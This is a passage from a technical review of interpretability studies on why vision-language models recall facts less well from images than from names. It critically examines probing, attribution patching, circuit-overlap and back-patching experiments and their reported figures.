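The LLaVA results are good evidence that the wording of the questions was not enough to identify the class. Each picture had one question, so the five models presumably received the same wording. Probes can read that wording most easily from a model's earliest layers, before much other information has mixed with it. If the wording had been enough, the probes should have done well in the early layers of the LLaVA models too, but they did poorly. Venhoff and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1 to vary its questions, which makes it harder for a probe to learn a link between wording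 and class from ten examples.

The wording of the questions could still have a smaller effect. Probe accuracy in the early LLaVA layers can be poor but still well above 2 percent, and part of that accuracy could come from the wording. If the different backbones represent words about equally well, the early-layer accuracy is a rough upper limit on how much the wording alone contributes. Training the same probes on the questions without pictures would measure that contribution directly.

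### How correct and incorrect answers form

Ashok and colleagues gave LLaVA, with a Vicuna-7B backbone, multiple-choice questions about pictures. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and recorded the probability of the letter it eventually chose.

The probability of the model's answer began to rise earlier and ended higher when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Correct answers gained most of their probability in layers 15–25, and answers that gained most of theirs later were often wrong. This fits the two-hop account, in which late recognition leads to late and unreliable recall.

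The delay might also simply reflect the model's uncertainty. For a wrong answer, the curve follows the probability of the wrong letter, so it shows that the model settled late on a mistake. An unsure model might do this on any hard question, including one that names the entity. Linking the delay to images would require the same curves for wrong answers to named questions, which Ashok and colleagues don't report.

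They also compared each picture-only run with one in which the model received both the picture and the name. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was higher for successes than for failures, and the difference grew steadily towards the final layers. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the items had passed the knowledge test. The run with the name therefore normally ends in the correct answer, and a successful picture-only run should end in a similar state. The differences in earlier layers are more informative, since they suggest that something was missing in the failures before the answer had formed.

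### Predicting failures from hidden states

Ashok and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect failures from the hidden state at layer 20. They compared the probes with always guessing the more common outcome, and with a threshold on perplexity, which is higher when the probability the model assigned to its own answer is lower. The figures are the percentage of cases each method classified correctly. The last row is for OKVQA, an existing set of questions that require general knowledge as well as an image.

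| Questions | Probe | Perplexity threshold | More common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST sums | 99.34 | 54.97 | 81.46 |
| CIFAR100 | 98.07 | 64.98 | 64.01 |
| Food101 | 94.61 | 67.66 | 66.47 |
| Landmarks | 92.55 | 68.32 | 52.80 |
| OKVQA | 64.32 | 60.16 | 51.34 |

The probes are over 92 percent accurate on the four matched sets but only four points better than perplexity on OKVQA. One likely reason is that OKVQA's questions had not gone through the recognition and knowledge tests, so wrong answers there have many causes.

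The high scores may also come from probes learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. The entity datasets pair each question with five pictures, so this could happen if some of the five were used for training and others for testing. Ashok and colleagues don't describe how they divided the items. The MNIST task has a similar weakness because it mixes addition with multiplication. If the model fails mostly at multiplication, a probe could score well just by detecting which operation the prompt contains.

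Ashok and colleagues tested the probes more strictly, training them on three datasets and testing them on a fourth. They used the probes to decide which questions the model should decline to answer. With the probe and perplexity combined, the model answered 3.8 percentage points more of the questions on average, and its error rate on them fell by 0.3 points. The paper reports these changes as an absolute increase of 7.87 percent and an absolute reduction of 0.9 percent, but its detailed results show that those figures are relative. On OKVQA, the probe did better without perplexity, raising the share of questions answered from 58.0 to 66.6 percent and lowering the error rate from 42.1 to 39.2 percent.

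Using four newer VLMs, Vo and colleagues trained probes for the harder task of predicting whether a model would answer correctly and, if not, why. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, on which a perfect classifier scores 100 and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of cases in the class being detected. Once a model had recognised the entity, probes on the last eight prompt tokens scored 62.7 at predicting whether it would answer correctly, compared with 29.6 for guessing. But when the answer was wrong, the best probes were barely better than guessing at distinguishing whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to recall it from the image, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8.

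So the hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be wrong, but very little about why. The matched sets couldn't test whether Ashok and colleagues' probes distinguish facts the model fails to recall from facts it lacks, because the knowledge test had already removed the facts it lacked. Their results therefore can't show that failures to recall a known fact have a distinct internal signature.

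Vo and colleagues also found that the state of the last image token was the best predictor of whether a model recognised the entity, but a poor predictor of whether it would answer correctly, scoring only 36.0. This would be expected if a model can recognise an entity from the image tokens, but successful recall depends on what happens at the question tokens.

### Early recognition does not shrink the gap

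The two-hop account attributes the recall gap to late recognition, so within a single model the gap should be smaller for entities that the model recognises early. Cohen and colleagues tested this in both versions of LLaVA-MORE. They classed an entity as early if the model could still name it when they froze the image tokens from one of the first five layers, and as late if the model needed more processing.

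| Model and entities | Accuracy by name (%) | Accuracy by image (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, early | 44.2 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 41 |
| CLIP, late | 34.7 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 44 |
| SigLIP, early | 41.7 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 44 |
| SigLIP, late | 33.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 50 |

The models answered more questions correctly about entities they identified early, but the gap between their accuracy with names and with images was slightly larger in points in both versions. The relative gap was slightly smaller, because accuracy with names was also higher for these entities. On either measure, most of the loss remained when the models identified the entity early.

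The small differences aren't good evidence in either direction, and Cohen and colleagues don't give a margin of error for them. Judging from the averages, about a third of the entities in the CLIP version and half in the SigLIP version were classed as early. If the gap varied from entity to entity with a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between the early and late groups would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from early recognition. If the split really separates early recognition from late, the data are hard to reconcile with late recognition causing most of a gap of 15 to 18 points.

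Accuracy by name was also higher for early entities, so Cohen and colleagues infer that the model recognises these entities early because it knows them well. They suggest that the identity, though available early in the image tokens, reaches the question tokens too late to help with recall. The delay would then be in the transfer of information rather than in recognition. The swapping experiment supports a late transfer in general, but the published results don't separate early from late entities, so they don't show whether the transfer is equally late for both.

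The split may also fail to pick out early recognition. The question tokens are still fully processed while the image tokens are frozen, so the model may use them to identify an "early" entity in the middle layers, as it does a "late" one. The two groups would then differ in how much the vision encoder helps, but there would be no reason to expect different gaps, and the result would not test the two-hop account.

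Another possibility is that the identity is present early, but in a form that the early MLP layers can't use. These layers process the image tokens as well as the question tokens, so they could in principle add facts about Robin Williams to the image tokens before his identity reaches the question. Venhoff and colleagues found that the image tokens entering three LLaVA models point in directions almost unrelated to those of the backbone's word embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input most resemble the states that words reach in layers 8–16. So the image tokens may arrive resembling words that have already passed through the early layers, and those layers may have little to add. In that case, faster recognition would not help, but changing the form of the image tokens might.

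Cohen and colleagues don't break the early and late groups down by type, so the mix of entities could also hide a benefit of early identification. Logos have the largest gap of any type in the SigLIP version, and a logo with the brand's name printed on it might survive freezing because the vision encoder has in effect read the name. If the early group contained more logos, its gap would look larger for that reason alone.

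The comparison between models favours timing as the explanation, but the comparison within LLaVA-MORE doesn't. The within-model comparison holds the training and the backbone constant, but its split depends on what is in the image tokens, while Venhoff and colleagues' probes depend on what has reached the question tokens. Both results would make sense if an entity's identity reached the question tokens late in LLaVA-MORE, however easy the picture was to recognise, and early in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Early arrival would probably not be enough to prevent losses, since Vo and colleagues found that both of those models miss some facts from the image that they can give once the question names the entity.

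A more direct test would be to train probes on LLaVA-MORE's question tokens and compare entities for which the model recalls equally many facts when given their names. If the timing explanation is right, an entity's identity should reach the question tokens earlier for entities whose facts the model can also recall from a picture.

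## Whether images and names use the same components

According to the two-hop account, a VLM recalls facts less well from an image when it identifies the entity too late to use the early layers that supply facts about a named entity. If so, a VLM with a large recall gap should use different parts of its backbone for photographs and names, while a VLM without a gap should use the same parts for both. Venhoff and colleagues found this pattern when they compared whole sublayers. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared heads and neurons, they found little overlap even in Gemma-3-12B, which has no gap on Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark.

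### Comparing sublayers with attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each state that researchers want to test. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, so a few runs cover every sublayer at once. Venhoff and colleagues applied it to five VLMs and their text-only backbones, using 100 questions that each model had answered correctly:

1. They run the model normally and store the output of every attention and MLP sublayer.
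2. They run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the entity's tokens. These are the name's tokens in the text-only model and the image tokens in the VLM.
3. They measure how far the noise has changed the model's prediction of the next token, using the KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions.
4. For each sublayer, they calculate the gradient of that divergence, which is how fast it would change if the sublayer's noisy output changed slightly. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and noisy outputs.

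score = | sum over dimensions of gradient × (clean output − noisy output) |

The score estimates how much the divergence would change if a sublayer's clean output replaced its noisy one at a given token. It assumes the effect is proportional to the change in output, which is less reliable for large changes. Because the score is an absolute value, it does not show whether restoring the sublayer would help or hurt.

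Too little noise leaves the answer unchanged and too much garbles the output, so Venhoff and colleagues tried noise of one to ten times the standard deviation of the input vectors and chose the level that brought the divergence closest to 2. That level was one or two times the standard deviation for most models, but six times for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

All the text-only models had two sites with high scores, one in the early layers at the entity's name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four text models, including some that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In those four models, MLP sublayers accounted for most of the effect at the name, and attention accounted for most of it at the answer.

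The three LLaVA models showed only the later site when they answered from images. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, with the early one now at the image tokens. This pattern matches the models' recall gaps, and Venhoff and colleagues conclude that Gemma and Qwen use a similar pathway for images and names.

The LLaVA models answered all of the traced questions correctly, so they can evidently recall some facts from a photograph without the early site. Its absence may still explain why they recall fewer facts than their backbones.

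The early site in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has more than one possible explanation. Noise on the image tokens damages all the visual information, including shapes and colours, so a sublayer that helps process the image would score highly even if it retrieved no facts about the entity.

Swapping one entity for another is a more specific test, because the model still receives an ordinary picture. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) did this with pictures and names, then restored the original activity for a whole group of tokens at one layer. MLP effects peaked in the early layers for name tokens and in the middle layers for image tokens. The paper attributes this difference to names being able to act early through their surface form, while the model must first combine information about a face from many image tokens. It warns that tracing alone can't show whether these layers store a person's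 identity or only pass it on.

### Early layers in LLaVA and the VQA-Constraints dataset

An earlier result seems to contradict the finding that the site is missing in LLaVA. Basu and colleagues found that early MLP layers are causally important when LLaVA answers factual questions about images, and that these layers are even earlier than the important ones in a text-only model.

Basu and colleagues' dataset, VQA-Constraints, has 9,700 questions by the paper's count, although the three parts it describes add up to about 7,700. Each question has a label marking the words that refer to the entity in the picture, such as "this building". GPT-4 added most of the labels, guided by hand-made examples, and the researchers checked them. One part of the dataset comes from 1,200 text questions that Meng and colleagues used. Basu and colleagues replaced the name in each question with a phrase like "this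 building" and found a picture to go with it. With these matched pairs, they could trace LLaVA-7B on the image versions and its language model, Vicuna-7B, on the original text questions.

Basu and colleagues corrupted the question but not the image. For a picture of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture. They then restored the original activity at one position at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. In LLaVA-7B, restoring even one of MLP layers 1 to 4 at the words "this building" had a strong effect. In Vicuna-7B, the important layers were 4 to 7, and an effect appeared only when they restored five layers together.

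This method can't detect an effect at the image tokens. The image comes before the question in LLaVA, so changing the question doesn't change any image-token state, and restoring those states has no effect. Basu and colleagues' early site is therefore at words in the question, while the site that Venhoff and colleagues found missing is at the image tokens.

That removes the direct contradiction, but Venhoff and colleagues also scored the question's tokens and found no early site there in the LLaVA models. The choice of corruption may account for the difference. Putting "Taj Mahal" in the question would be expected to make the early MLP layers add facts about the Taj Mahal, such as its location in India. Restoring the layers' original activity removes those facts, which would make "Seattle" more likely even if the same layers had retrieved nothing about the Space Needle. Basu and colleagues'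 result may therefore partly reflect early layers recalling facts from a name, as they do in text-only models. Swapping the picture while keeping the wording fixed would separate the two effects.

Basu and colleagues have other evidence that information from the image reaches these words early. In the first attention layer, the last 36 or so of the 576 image tokens contribute much more to "this building" than the rest. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image. But the contributions show only that something passes between the tokens, and the answer may not depend on it. The last image tokens may attract more attention because they are nearest to the question.

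Basu and colleagues then changed the weights of a single early MLP layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 percent. Editing middle or late layers also worked, though less well. The experiment shows that editing an early layer can make LLaVA give a new answer to a picture and question, but not that LLaVA normally retrieves its facts from that layer.

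They had changed the wording only because the usual noise method failed. When they added noise to the image tokens and the referring words, restoring ten layers at one position recovered nothing, presumably because hundreds of other tokens were still noisy. Venhoff and colleagues also added noise to LLaVA's image tokens, so the method may have failed to detect an early site there too. That seems less likely, because they adjusted the noise for each model and combined scores across all the image tokens. The same method also found the later site in LLaVA and both sites in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

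### Choosing which positions to patch

A study of colour shows how much a result can depend on the position that researchers patch. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs pictures that conflict with prior knowledge, such as a blue banana. They ran each model on the altered picture and patched in states from a run with a yellow banana. They patched near the layer where the answer based on the picture first overtakes the one based on prior knowledge.

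Patching only the last token changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0 to 1 percent of cases and left 90 to 98 percent of outputs unchanged. Patching every token changed the answer in 60 to 84 percent of cases across nine models, each tested on 100 pictures. The image tokens accounted for most of the effect, and patching only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent of answers.

Whether last-token patching changes a VLM's prediction depends partly on the layer. After the final layer, replacing the last token's state would replace the prediction itself. At the layers Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched, the image tokens still carried "blue", and this information could reach the last token again in later layers. Their conclusion is therefore too general. They conclude that last-token patching, a common method for text-only models, does not work for VLMs because visual information is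 spread over many tokens.

Patching the image tokens alone gave 97 to 101 percent of the full effect in most of the nine models Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched, but only 81 percent in InternVL2 and 70 percent in Qwen2-VL. They attribute this difference to architecture, but it also fits an explanation based on depth. The visual answer takes over latest in these two models, at 66 and 71 percent of the way through the layers, and by then more of the information may already have moved to the text tokens.

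Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did change answers by patching only the last token. They kept the picture the same and asked either what colour a strawberry is "here" or what colour it is "usually". In the critical layers, which began 52 to 76 percent of the way through the five models they tested, patching the last token's state could switch answers between the colour in the picture and the usual one. They acknowledge that their method may underestimate components that act earlier, while the model processes the image tokens.

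Neither study tests recall of facts from a photograph of an entity, but the same problem applies. Researchers who patched only the last token would find the later of the two sites and could miss the early one, where the LLaVA models differ from their backbones. Venhoff and colleagues avoid this by scoring every position, as do Nikankin and colleagues.

### Finding circuits of heads and neurons

Nikankin and colleagues look for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: factual recall, counting objects, arithmetic, identifying the colour of an object from its place in a row, and judging the mood of a scene. They count a head or neuron separately at each token position where it acts.

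They score each component with a version of attribution patching, using the logit difference (LD) between the answers to two paired prompts, such as those about Dennis Rodman and a tennis player:

E = | (a′ − a) × (1/k) × Σ ∂LDᵢ/∂a |, for i = 1 to k

Here, a is the component's activity on the original prompt and a′ is its activity on the second prompt. The gradient is averaged over k = 5 blends of the two prompts' input vectors, where blend i is i/5 of the way from the second prompt to the original. Venhoff and colleagues take the gradient only at the noisy run, so their estimate is more likely to be wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the change.

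After averaging the scores over three-quarters of the prompts, Nikankin and colleagues keep the highest-scoring components and test them on the remaining quarter. Every component outside the circuit receives its activity from the second prompt. They measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD all replaced) / (LD intact − LD all replaced)

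Suppose "basketball" leads "tennis" by 6 logits in the intact model and trails by 6 when every component is replaced. A circuit that leaves "basketball" ahead by 3.6 has a faithfulness of (3.6 + 6) / (6 + 6), or 80 percent. A circuit that leaves them tied would score 50 percent. Nikankin and colleagues use the smallest circuit that scores above 80 percent.

Their results for factual recall are below, with all values in percent.

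| | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by name | 73.5 | 83.4 | 80.7 |
| Accuracy by image | 68.1 | 45.0 | 66.5 |
| Components needed by name | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Components needed by image | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Faithfulness by name | 82.6 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness by image | 82.7 | 94.6 | 92.8 |

The accuracies match the relative gaps given earlier, about 18 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 46 percent for Pixtral-12B. In each model, the image circuit is four times as large as the name circuit. Nikankin and colleagues expected larger image circuits because an image takes up many more tokens than a name, and each token has its own components. This explains why the image circuit has more components. It explains less well why the circuit makes up a larger percentage of all components, if that total also grows with the length of the prompt.

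The two 20 percent circuits may also be larger than necessary. Their faithfulness is far above the 80 percent threshold, and no task has a circuit between 10 and 20 percent in size. The paper describes testing every whole percentage, but this pattern suggests that Nikankin and colleagues tested few sizes in that range. If so, a smaller circuit might also have met the threshold.

### How much the circuits overlap

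To compare circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divide each one into three parts. One part works at the tokens that present the entity or other subject matter, which they call the data positions. The others work at the question's tokens and at the last token. They then calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the corresponding parts and adjust it for chance:

IoU = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

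normalised IoU = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

The random IoU comes from randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes. A score of zero means the circuits overlap no more than expected by chance, and 100 percent means they are identical. Nikankin and colleagues calculate IoU separately for heads and neurons and average the two, because neurons are far more numerous and would otherwise dominate the score.

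The average overlap across the five tasks is close to zero at the data positions, 12 percent at the question positions and 38 percent at the last position. Nikankin and colleagues chart factual recall separately but give these figures only as averages. They also report an overall average of 18 percent, which would be the mean of the three parts if the overlap at the data positions were about 4 percent.

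These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they may be, because two circuits of different sizes can't reach 100 percent. Gemma-3-12B's factual recall circuits contain 5 percent of the components for names and 20 percent for images. Even if every component in the name circuit were also in the image circuit, the IoU would be only 5/20, or 25 percent. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 4 percent, so the highest possible normalised score is about 22 percent. A score of 12 percent would mean that about two-thirds of the name circuit's components were also in the image circuit, compared with the one-fifth expected by chance.

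The paper doesn't report the sizes of the question parts, so that calculation assumes they have the same relative sizes as the whole circuits. If the whole-circuit sizes applied at every position, the highest possible average overlap across all models and tasks would be about 38 percent. The last position reaches that figure, so either the circuits share nearly everything there or, more probably, their sizes are closer. "Largely disjoint" is a safe description of the data positions, but less clearly right for the other two. The share of each name circuit that also appears in the image circuit would be more informative.

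### Exchanging parts between circuits

To find out whether different components do the same work, Nikankin and colleagues exchange one part of the name circuit for the corresponding part of the image circuit, and vice versa. For the question part, the result is the average of two scores:

exchange score = ½ × (F text + F image)

F text is the faithfulness of the text circuit on text prompts when its question part comes from the image circuit. F image is the faithfulness of the image circuit on image prompts when its question part comes from the text circuit. Both scores are scaled so that zero is the score when the exchanged part is replaced with an equal number of random components, and one is the faithfulness of the original circuit.

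Swapping the question parts or the last-token parts had little effect in any task, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use different components for images and text, and that these components do similar work at the question and last positions but different work when processing the image or text itself.

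The test exchanges only the list of components that stay active and doesn't move any activity from an image run into a text run. A successful exchange therefore means that the components important for images are also sufficient for text at those positions. Nikankin and colleagues' explanation is that separate components perform the same function. Alternatively, the few components that both circuits share could account for most of the performance. IoU wouldn't reflect this because it weights crucial and marginal attention heads equally. Repeating the exchange without the shared components would show which explanation is right.

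The failed exchange at the data positions has a simpler interpretation, though the test is cruder there. Name tokens can't be matched to image tokens, so Nikankin and colleagues keep each exchanged component active at every data position. A component that is useful at only one token of a name would then be active across the whole image. But keeping extra components active shouldn't make a circuit worse than random, so the result is still reasonable evidence that images and names need different components at this stage.

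### Two accounts of Gemma-3-12B

Both groups studied Gemma-3-12B, and their findings can be compared position by position. The figures from Nikankin and colleagues are averages over three models and five tasks.

| Tokens | Important layers, from Venhoff and colleagues | Shared components, from Nikankin and colleagues | Effect of exchanging parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity (name or image) | Early layers in both cases | Near zero | Performance falls to the random level |
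| Question | Neither of the two main sites | 12 percent | Little loss |
| Last token | Middle-to-late layers in both cases | 38 percent | Little loss |

At the last token, the model relies on the same layers for images and names, shares many heads and neurons between them, and can use the components for one to process the other with little loss. Together, these findings suggest that it handles both in much the same way at this stage.

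For the entity's tokens, Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion is harder to reconcile with Nikankin and colleagues' results. The measurements are compatible, since one layer can contain different neurons for images and names. But if early MLP layers added facts to an image of the Space Needle in the same way as they do to its name, one would expect the image and the name to share some neurons, or at least to use interchangeable components, and Nikankin and colleagues found neither.

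The early layers may do different jobs for the two kinds of input, adding facts to a name but working out what an image shows. Both jobs would produce an early site when researchers add noise to the entity's tokens. Alternatively, the early layers may recall facts from images too, but through neurons that learned to do so during training on images. The exchange would also fail in that case, because those neurons would respond to visual features and not to words.

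The tests also used different questions, and Gemma-3-12B did worse with images than with names on Nikankin and colleagues' questions but not on the others. Running both analyses on the same questions would show whether the disagreement about the entity's tokens persists.

Using separate components for images and text doesn't by itself make a model worse with images. The overlap at the data positions is close to zero in all three models Nikankin and colleagues tested, but the relative gap on factual recall is about 7 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B and 46 percent in Pixtral-12B. On the counting task, Pixtral-12B scores higher with images (66.1 percent) than with text (49.3 percent).

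## Interventions that restore recall from images

LLaVA models may lose facts about a pictured entity because they recognise it too late for the early layers to supply those facts. If so, compensating for the delay should restore some of the lost answers. Researchers have tried this inside the model, by inserting the missing early-layer output or sending image-token states back to earlier layers, and from outside, by having the model write the entity's name before it answers.

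### Inserting the early layers' output

Venhoff and colleagues ran the insertion experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, the three models in which they had found no early site for images. For each model, they picked 100 questions that the text-only backbone answered correctly from the name and the VLM answered wrongly from the image. They recorded the backbone's early MLP outputs at the name and inserted them into the VLM's run on the image. According to the two-hop account, the VLM lacks exactly these outputs, so inserting them should make it answer correctly.

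The image prompt has no tokens for the name, so the outputs have no obvious place to go. Venhoff and colleagues choose a place for each question with a search they call heuristic patching:

1. They run the backbone on the named question and store its MLP outputs at the name's tokens, for a chosen range of layers.
2. They set a target for the VLM's next token. If the two models predict different tokens, the target is a higher logit for the backbone's token and a lower one for the VLM's. If the predictions match, the target is closer agreement with the backbone over its ten most likely tokens.
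3. For every position p where the name's outputs could start, they estimate how far the insertion would move the VLM towards the target.
4. They insert the outputs at the highest-scoring position, in all the chosen layers, and check whether the VLM's answer is now correct.

The estimate in the third step uses gradients, as in attribution patching, but keeps the sign so that harmful positions score low:

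score(p) = sum over layers of the average over tokens of [gradient × (backbone output − VLM output)]

The insertion corrected 35 percent of the failures on average, compared with 16 percent when Venhoff and colleagues chose the position at random. With 300 questions in all, the sampling error on this 19-point difference is about 7 points.

The comparison is still not quite fair, because the search works towards the backbone's answer, which is correct for all of these questions, and random patching doesn't use that answer. A stricter control would run the same search with MLP outputs from a different entity's name, to see how many answers the search alone can restore. However, it's unclear how strongly the search favours the right answer. The benchmark's prompts require every answer to begin with the same characters. If the patching runs used those prompts, the two models would usually predict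 the same next token, and the target would contain little information about the answer.

Venhoff and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model, so the 35 percent figure is probably a little too high. Performance fell with larger ranges, which they take as a sign that the early MLP layers matter most. It could also mean that overwriting more layers does more damage.

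A bigger problem is that the inserted outputs may contain the fact itself. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add an entity's attributes to its name, so the outputs for "Perito Moreno Glacier" may already encode "Argentina". If so, the VLM only has to carry the answer to the last token. The experiment is good evidence that LLaVA's later layers can use a fact once it is present in an image prompt, but weaker evidence about why the fact was missing. LLaVA might recognize the glacier too late, or its image tokens might identify the glacier early but in a form the MLP layers can't use. Inserting only the name's input vectors would be a better test, because the VLM's own early layers would then have to retrieve the fact.

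The VLM had failed every question in the test, so an intervention could not lower its score. Almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones, which may explain much of the 16 percent for random patching. For the same reason, correcting 35 percent of these failures isn't the same as closing 35 percent of the recall gap, although the paper equates the two. The insertion might also spoil answers the VLM had got right.

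### Removing MLP output at the image tokens

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) ran the converse experiment, removing the MLP output at the image tokens to see whether the model relied less on stored facts. They gave VLMs a passage containing a false statement about an entity, then named or showed the entity and asked about it. They used only entities that the model could identify and facts that it could recall without the passage.

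Most of the models were more likely to ignore the passage and give the stored fact when they were given a picture of the entity instead of its name. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer in 2 percent of cases with the name and 83 percent with the picture. For Gemma-3-27B, the difference on the same question was under 1 percentage point.

Paraselli and colleagues then disabled the MLP sublayers at the entity's tokens, five layers at a time. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the preference shifted most strongly from the stored fact to the passage when early sublayers were disabled at the image tokens. These are the two models in which Venhoff and colleagues had found an early site for images, and the result suggests that this site helps to recall facts. But a model that can no longer recognise a building can't recall its location either, so the early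 layers might still contribute only to recognition.

Paraselli and colleagues also attribute their result to slow recognition. When the question names the entity, early attention to the passage suppresses the MLP layers that would add the stored fact. With a picture, they argue, the model identifies the entity too late for this suppression to work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the two-hop account. If the model identifies the entity too late for attention to the passage to take effect, it is unclear how early MLP layers can already use that identity to add facts.

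### Back-patching the image tokens

Back-patching copies image-token states from later layers into earlier ones. Nikankin and colleagues tried it because image tokens grow more similar to the tokens of a matching text in later layers, but the similarity peaks only after information from the image has passed to the rest of the prompt. They copied the states from one, three or five neighbouring layers into an equally wide block of earlier layers. If late recognition causes the recall gap, accuracy should rise, especially when the states are copied into the earliest layers.

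Over all five of their tasks, back-patching raised accuracy with images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32 percent of the gap with text. Much of this came from other tasks. Pixtral-12B, for example, gained 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene. The results for factual recall are far smaller:

| | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between name and image (points) | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
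| Gain from back-patching (points) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of the gap closed | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| Best source and destination (middle of a five-layer block) | 11 to 6 | 32 to 18 | 34 to 20 |

Even these gains may be due to chance. Nikankin and colleagues tried every combination of source, destination and block width within a set range and reported the best. By their description, that is up to 1,725 combinations for Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. Its best gain of 1.8 points is about 23 of the 1,265 image prompts. The best destinations don't match the prediction well either. In Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, they are around layers 18 and 20, whereas Gemma-3-12B's counting and arithmetic improved most when states were copied to around layer 5.

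Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help regardless of what the states contain. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the tokens of the text prompts, which are already text. The gains were smaller than with images in about 79 percent of cases. But for factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the control produced larger gains in over half of the layer combinations, even though accuracy with text starts higher and has less room to rise. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the "limited benefit" for factual recall and suggest that the model may need more processing at the question's tokens. This would fit Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that the delay comes from moving the identity from the image to the question.

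Venhoff and colleagues used back-patching as a second baseline for their insertion experiment. It corrected 13 percent of the failures, about the same as random patching. Another group found that back-patching closes a third of the gap on average across five tasks, but they also found little benefit on factual recall.

The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the experiments have so little in common. Venhoff and colleagues tested LLaVA models on varied questions about Wikipedia subjects, while Nikankin and colleagues tested more heavily trained models on three questions with one-word answers. The measures also differ, because the 13 percent figure includes only corrected failures, while a change in accuracy also subtracts any correct answers that back-patching makes wrong.

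Venhoff and colleagues' choice of layers also makes back-patching a weak test of their explanation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, they copied image-token states from layers 6–16 into layers 1–11. This overwrites what layers 1–11 compute at the image tokens, so the early MLP layers cannot add facts there. Only the question's tokens could benefit, by reading more developed image tokens sooner. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied the states into layers 13–23, which are past the early layers. Copying later states into a single layer at the bottom of the model would test the explanation more directly, because nearly all the early layers would then process those states.

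Back-patching would also do little in a model whose image tokens barely change from layer to layer. Shanbhag and colleagues found such small changes in PaliGemma-3B, where the cosine similarity between the image-token states of successive layers was still about 0.91 at layers 14 and 15. But small changes can add up over many layers, and Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens became more like text in the models they tested.

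### Writing the name before answering

A simpler way to work around late recognition is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues asked each VLM to describe the image, identify the entity, summarise what it knew about it, and then answer. This turns a question about an image into one about a name, so under the two-hop account, reasoning should help more with images than with names. To test this, they also had the text baselines reason before answering. The changes in brackets are relative to direct answers.

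| Model | By name, with reasoning (%) | By image, with reasoning (%) | Gap without reasoning (points) | Gap with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 46 (+5) | 28 (+5) | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 45 (+4) | 30 (+6) | 17 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45 (+1) | 37 (+9) | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 72 (+4) | 71 (+15) | 12 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35 (+5) | 18 (−1) | 11 | 17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 45 (+4) | 48 (+12) | 5 | −3 |
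| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 42 (+6) | 40 (+9) | 5 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 79 (+4) | 77 (+6) | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 79 (+2) | 79 (+6) | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 70 (+4) | 70 (+7) | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35 (+5) | 43 (+15) | 2 | −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41 (+1) | 46 (+6) | 0 | −5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 (+7) | 57 (+11) | 0 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52 (+3) | 56 (+3) | −4 | −4 |

The prediction holds for 11 of the 14 models. The average gain from reasoning is 7.8 points with images and 3.9 with names, so roughly half of the improvement with images also occurs when the question already gives the name.

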